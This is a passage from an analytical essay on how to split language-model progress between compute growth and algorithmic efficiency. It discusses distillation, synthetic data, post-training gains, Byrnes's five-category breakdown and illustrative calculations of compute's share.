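The 3% figure is doubtful. Sanh and colleagues report that DistilBERT trained for about 90 hours on eight chips, or 720 chip hours, but give no figure for BERT. They compare this with RoBERTa, a later model, which took a day on 1,024 chips of the same type, or 24,576 chip hours. DistilBERT used 2.9% of that, so the 3% may refer to RoBERTa. The comparison also treats 97% of BERT's score as equal performance, although an ordinary model that scored 77.0 would probably also have needed less compute than BERT.

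Evidence from newer models suggests smaller savings across a wide range of tasks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. With this training, called distillation, the Qwen models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA, a difficult science test, and orders of magnitude less on MATH, a set of competition problems. Ho, who also wrote this post, thinks distillation probably reduces the compute needed several-fold on broad benchmarks and by more on narrow ones, but he calls the evidence patchy.

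Synthetic data creates the same accounting problem. When a large model writes training text for a smaller one, the formula C ≈ 6ND includes the compute for training the smaller model, but not the compute for training the large model or generating the text. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argued that synthetic data should still count as algorithmic progress, because better algorithms produce it. That is reasonable for the method of generating the text, but not for the compute used to train the large model.

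Ho notes that ordinary distillation lets a smaller model reach capabilities the teacher already has, but does not let developers go beyond them with the teacher's compute. The problem also affects larger models. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), most frontier developers now use reinforcement learning to train several specialist models, then distill their skills into a single model. A compute estimate that covers only the final model would leave out the compute used to train the specialists.

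### Training after pre-training

Ho and colleagues studied only pre-training, so they left out post-training methods such as fine-tuning a model on good answers or rewarding it for correct solutions. Loss on ordinary text would be a poor measure of these methods, because a model that learns to work through mathematics problems step by step may solve many more of them without getting better at predicting a Wikipedia article.

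Studies that use benchmark scores include some of the gains from post-training, since the models they compare have usually been post-trained. But developers publish little about how much compute post-training takes. Ho concludes that all the published estimates mostly reflect pre-training and capture post-training only in part.

Counting only pre-training compute can distort the split. In an invented example, a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training two years in a row, while post-training grows from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The second model performs as well as the first year's methods would have with 20 times the first year's total compute. Researchers who record only pre-training would see no growth in compute and attribute the whole 20-fold gain to algorithms. But total compute about doubled and efficiency improved about tenfold, so compute accounts for about 23% of the gain on a log scale.

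Researchers have made a few estimates of post-training gains alone:

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues (2023) | Usually 5-fold to 30-fold for one technique | Back-of-the-envelope calculations |
| Ho and Berg (2025) | About 10-fold from early reasoning models | Trend lines on tests such as GPQA and MATH |
| Anthropic | 3-fold a year | An informal estimate with no stated reasoning |

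All three appear in the appendix to Ho's post. The range from Davidson and colleagues is the rougher of the first two, and it describes the gains from individual techniques on the tasks they help with. Multiplying these gains together would be a mistake, because two techniques may fix the same errors. The range is also not a yearly rate, which would depend on how many techniques developers adopted each year.

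The tenfold estimate for reasoning models has a firmer basis, since it uses the scores of actual models. But it applies to mathematics and science tests, where reasoning is especially useful, and it measures a single change in method, so it gives no reason to expect another tenfold gain each year. Anthropic's figure is too informal to rely on heavily.

### Byrnes's breakdown

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes divides the progress into five categories and argues that only one fits the usual idea of a better learning algorithm.

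| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | Mixture-of-experts models, better optimisers | Probably less than 10-fold since 2018, beyond the transformer and the Chinchilla correction |
| Longer contexts | Attention methods that need less memory | Very important, but hard to quantify |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision numbers | Perhaps 20-fold over a crude early version, or 3-fold over a later one |
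| Data | Expert-written examples, synthetic data, distillation | Important, but of unknown size |
| New abilities and kinds of training | Human feedback, reasoning, images | Not really measurable as efficiency |

For learning algorithms, Byrnes allows a gain of up to threefold from mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5-fold from five smaller changes combined, and twofold from tricks that earlier experiments left out. These multiply to about ninefold, whereas a halving time of eight months would give about 1,400-fold over seven years. Byrnes attributes most of the difference to the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales.

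In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that algorithmic progress was running at about fourfold a year. Byrnes is sceptical of this estimate too, and suspects it counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, buys more chips and finds that the larger system reaches only 40%. If its engineers restore the 60%, they make training 1.5 times as fast. But if researchers calculate the growth in compute from the number of chips and a constant 60% utilisation, that growth already includes the gain.

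A commenter collected figures that support the idea that such work mostly maintains utilisation as systems grow. Utilisation was 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. But the same commenter thought Byrnes had underestimated learning algorithms, and listed many innovations that the earlier experiments had not tested. One of them, the optimiser Muon, may give a twofold gain by itself.

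Reinforcement learning lets a smaller model match a larger one that has had only pre-training, so researchers can express its benefit as a saving in compute, as in the tenfold estimate for reasoning models. Another objection is that this method works less well for abilities that pre-training alone would not have produced at any realistic scale.

Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small project that matches GPT-2 at about one six-hundredth of the cost. Cheaper hardware accounts for a sixfold reduction, and he suggests that the rest came from better data (eightfold), learning algorithms (fivefold) and optimisation (2.5-fold). Optimisation does not reduce the number of operations, and without it data accounts for 56% of the efficiency gain on a log scale. Byrnes chose his three guesses to fit the total, and he says he has no experience training language models. His figures for data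 and algorithms are still fairly close to the 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold gains in the experiment with old and new data.

### How the classification changes compute's share

Moving a gain from algorithms to compute leaves total progress unchanged. If T is the total growth in effective compute and m is the factor that moves, then

increase in compute's log share = log m / log T.

The next table gives illustrative calculations that apply this kind of accounting to two starting points. The first uses the figures Ho and colleagues give for 2014 to 2023, a million-fold growth in compute and a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Compute's share is then 58%. The second is a recent three-year period in which compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows sixfold a year, a rate close to the main estimate from combined benchmark scores. Compute's share in that period is 47%.

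| Change in the accounting | Compute's share before | Compute's share after |
|---|---|---|
| Give better data its own share | 58% | 58% (data 28%, other algorithms 14%) |
| Leave gains from better data out of the total | 58% | 80% |
| Credit better data to compute scaling | 58% | 86% |
| Add one post-training technique worth 5-fold to 30-fold | 58% | 51–54% |
| Count a teacher that used twice the final model's compute | 47% | 58% |
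| Count post-training that doubles the final model's compute | 47% | 54% |
| Leave out a 10-fold gain from reasoning | 47% | 61% |

The first three rows assume that data supplied 66% of the efficiency gain, as in the small-scale experiment. That share is probably too high for a study based on loss, and a lower one would bring the second and third results closer to 58%. Most researchers would not go as far as the third row, but it extends a choice Ho and colleagues made when they counted larger datasets as part of compute scaling.

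The teacher row applies only if the final model learned from a larger one and the model at the start of the period did not. If both had teachers of the same relative size, counting the teachers would triple compute at both the start and the end of the period and leave its growth unchanged. The same holds for post-training, so leaving it out matters most in years when developers were expanding it faster than pre-training.
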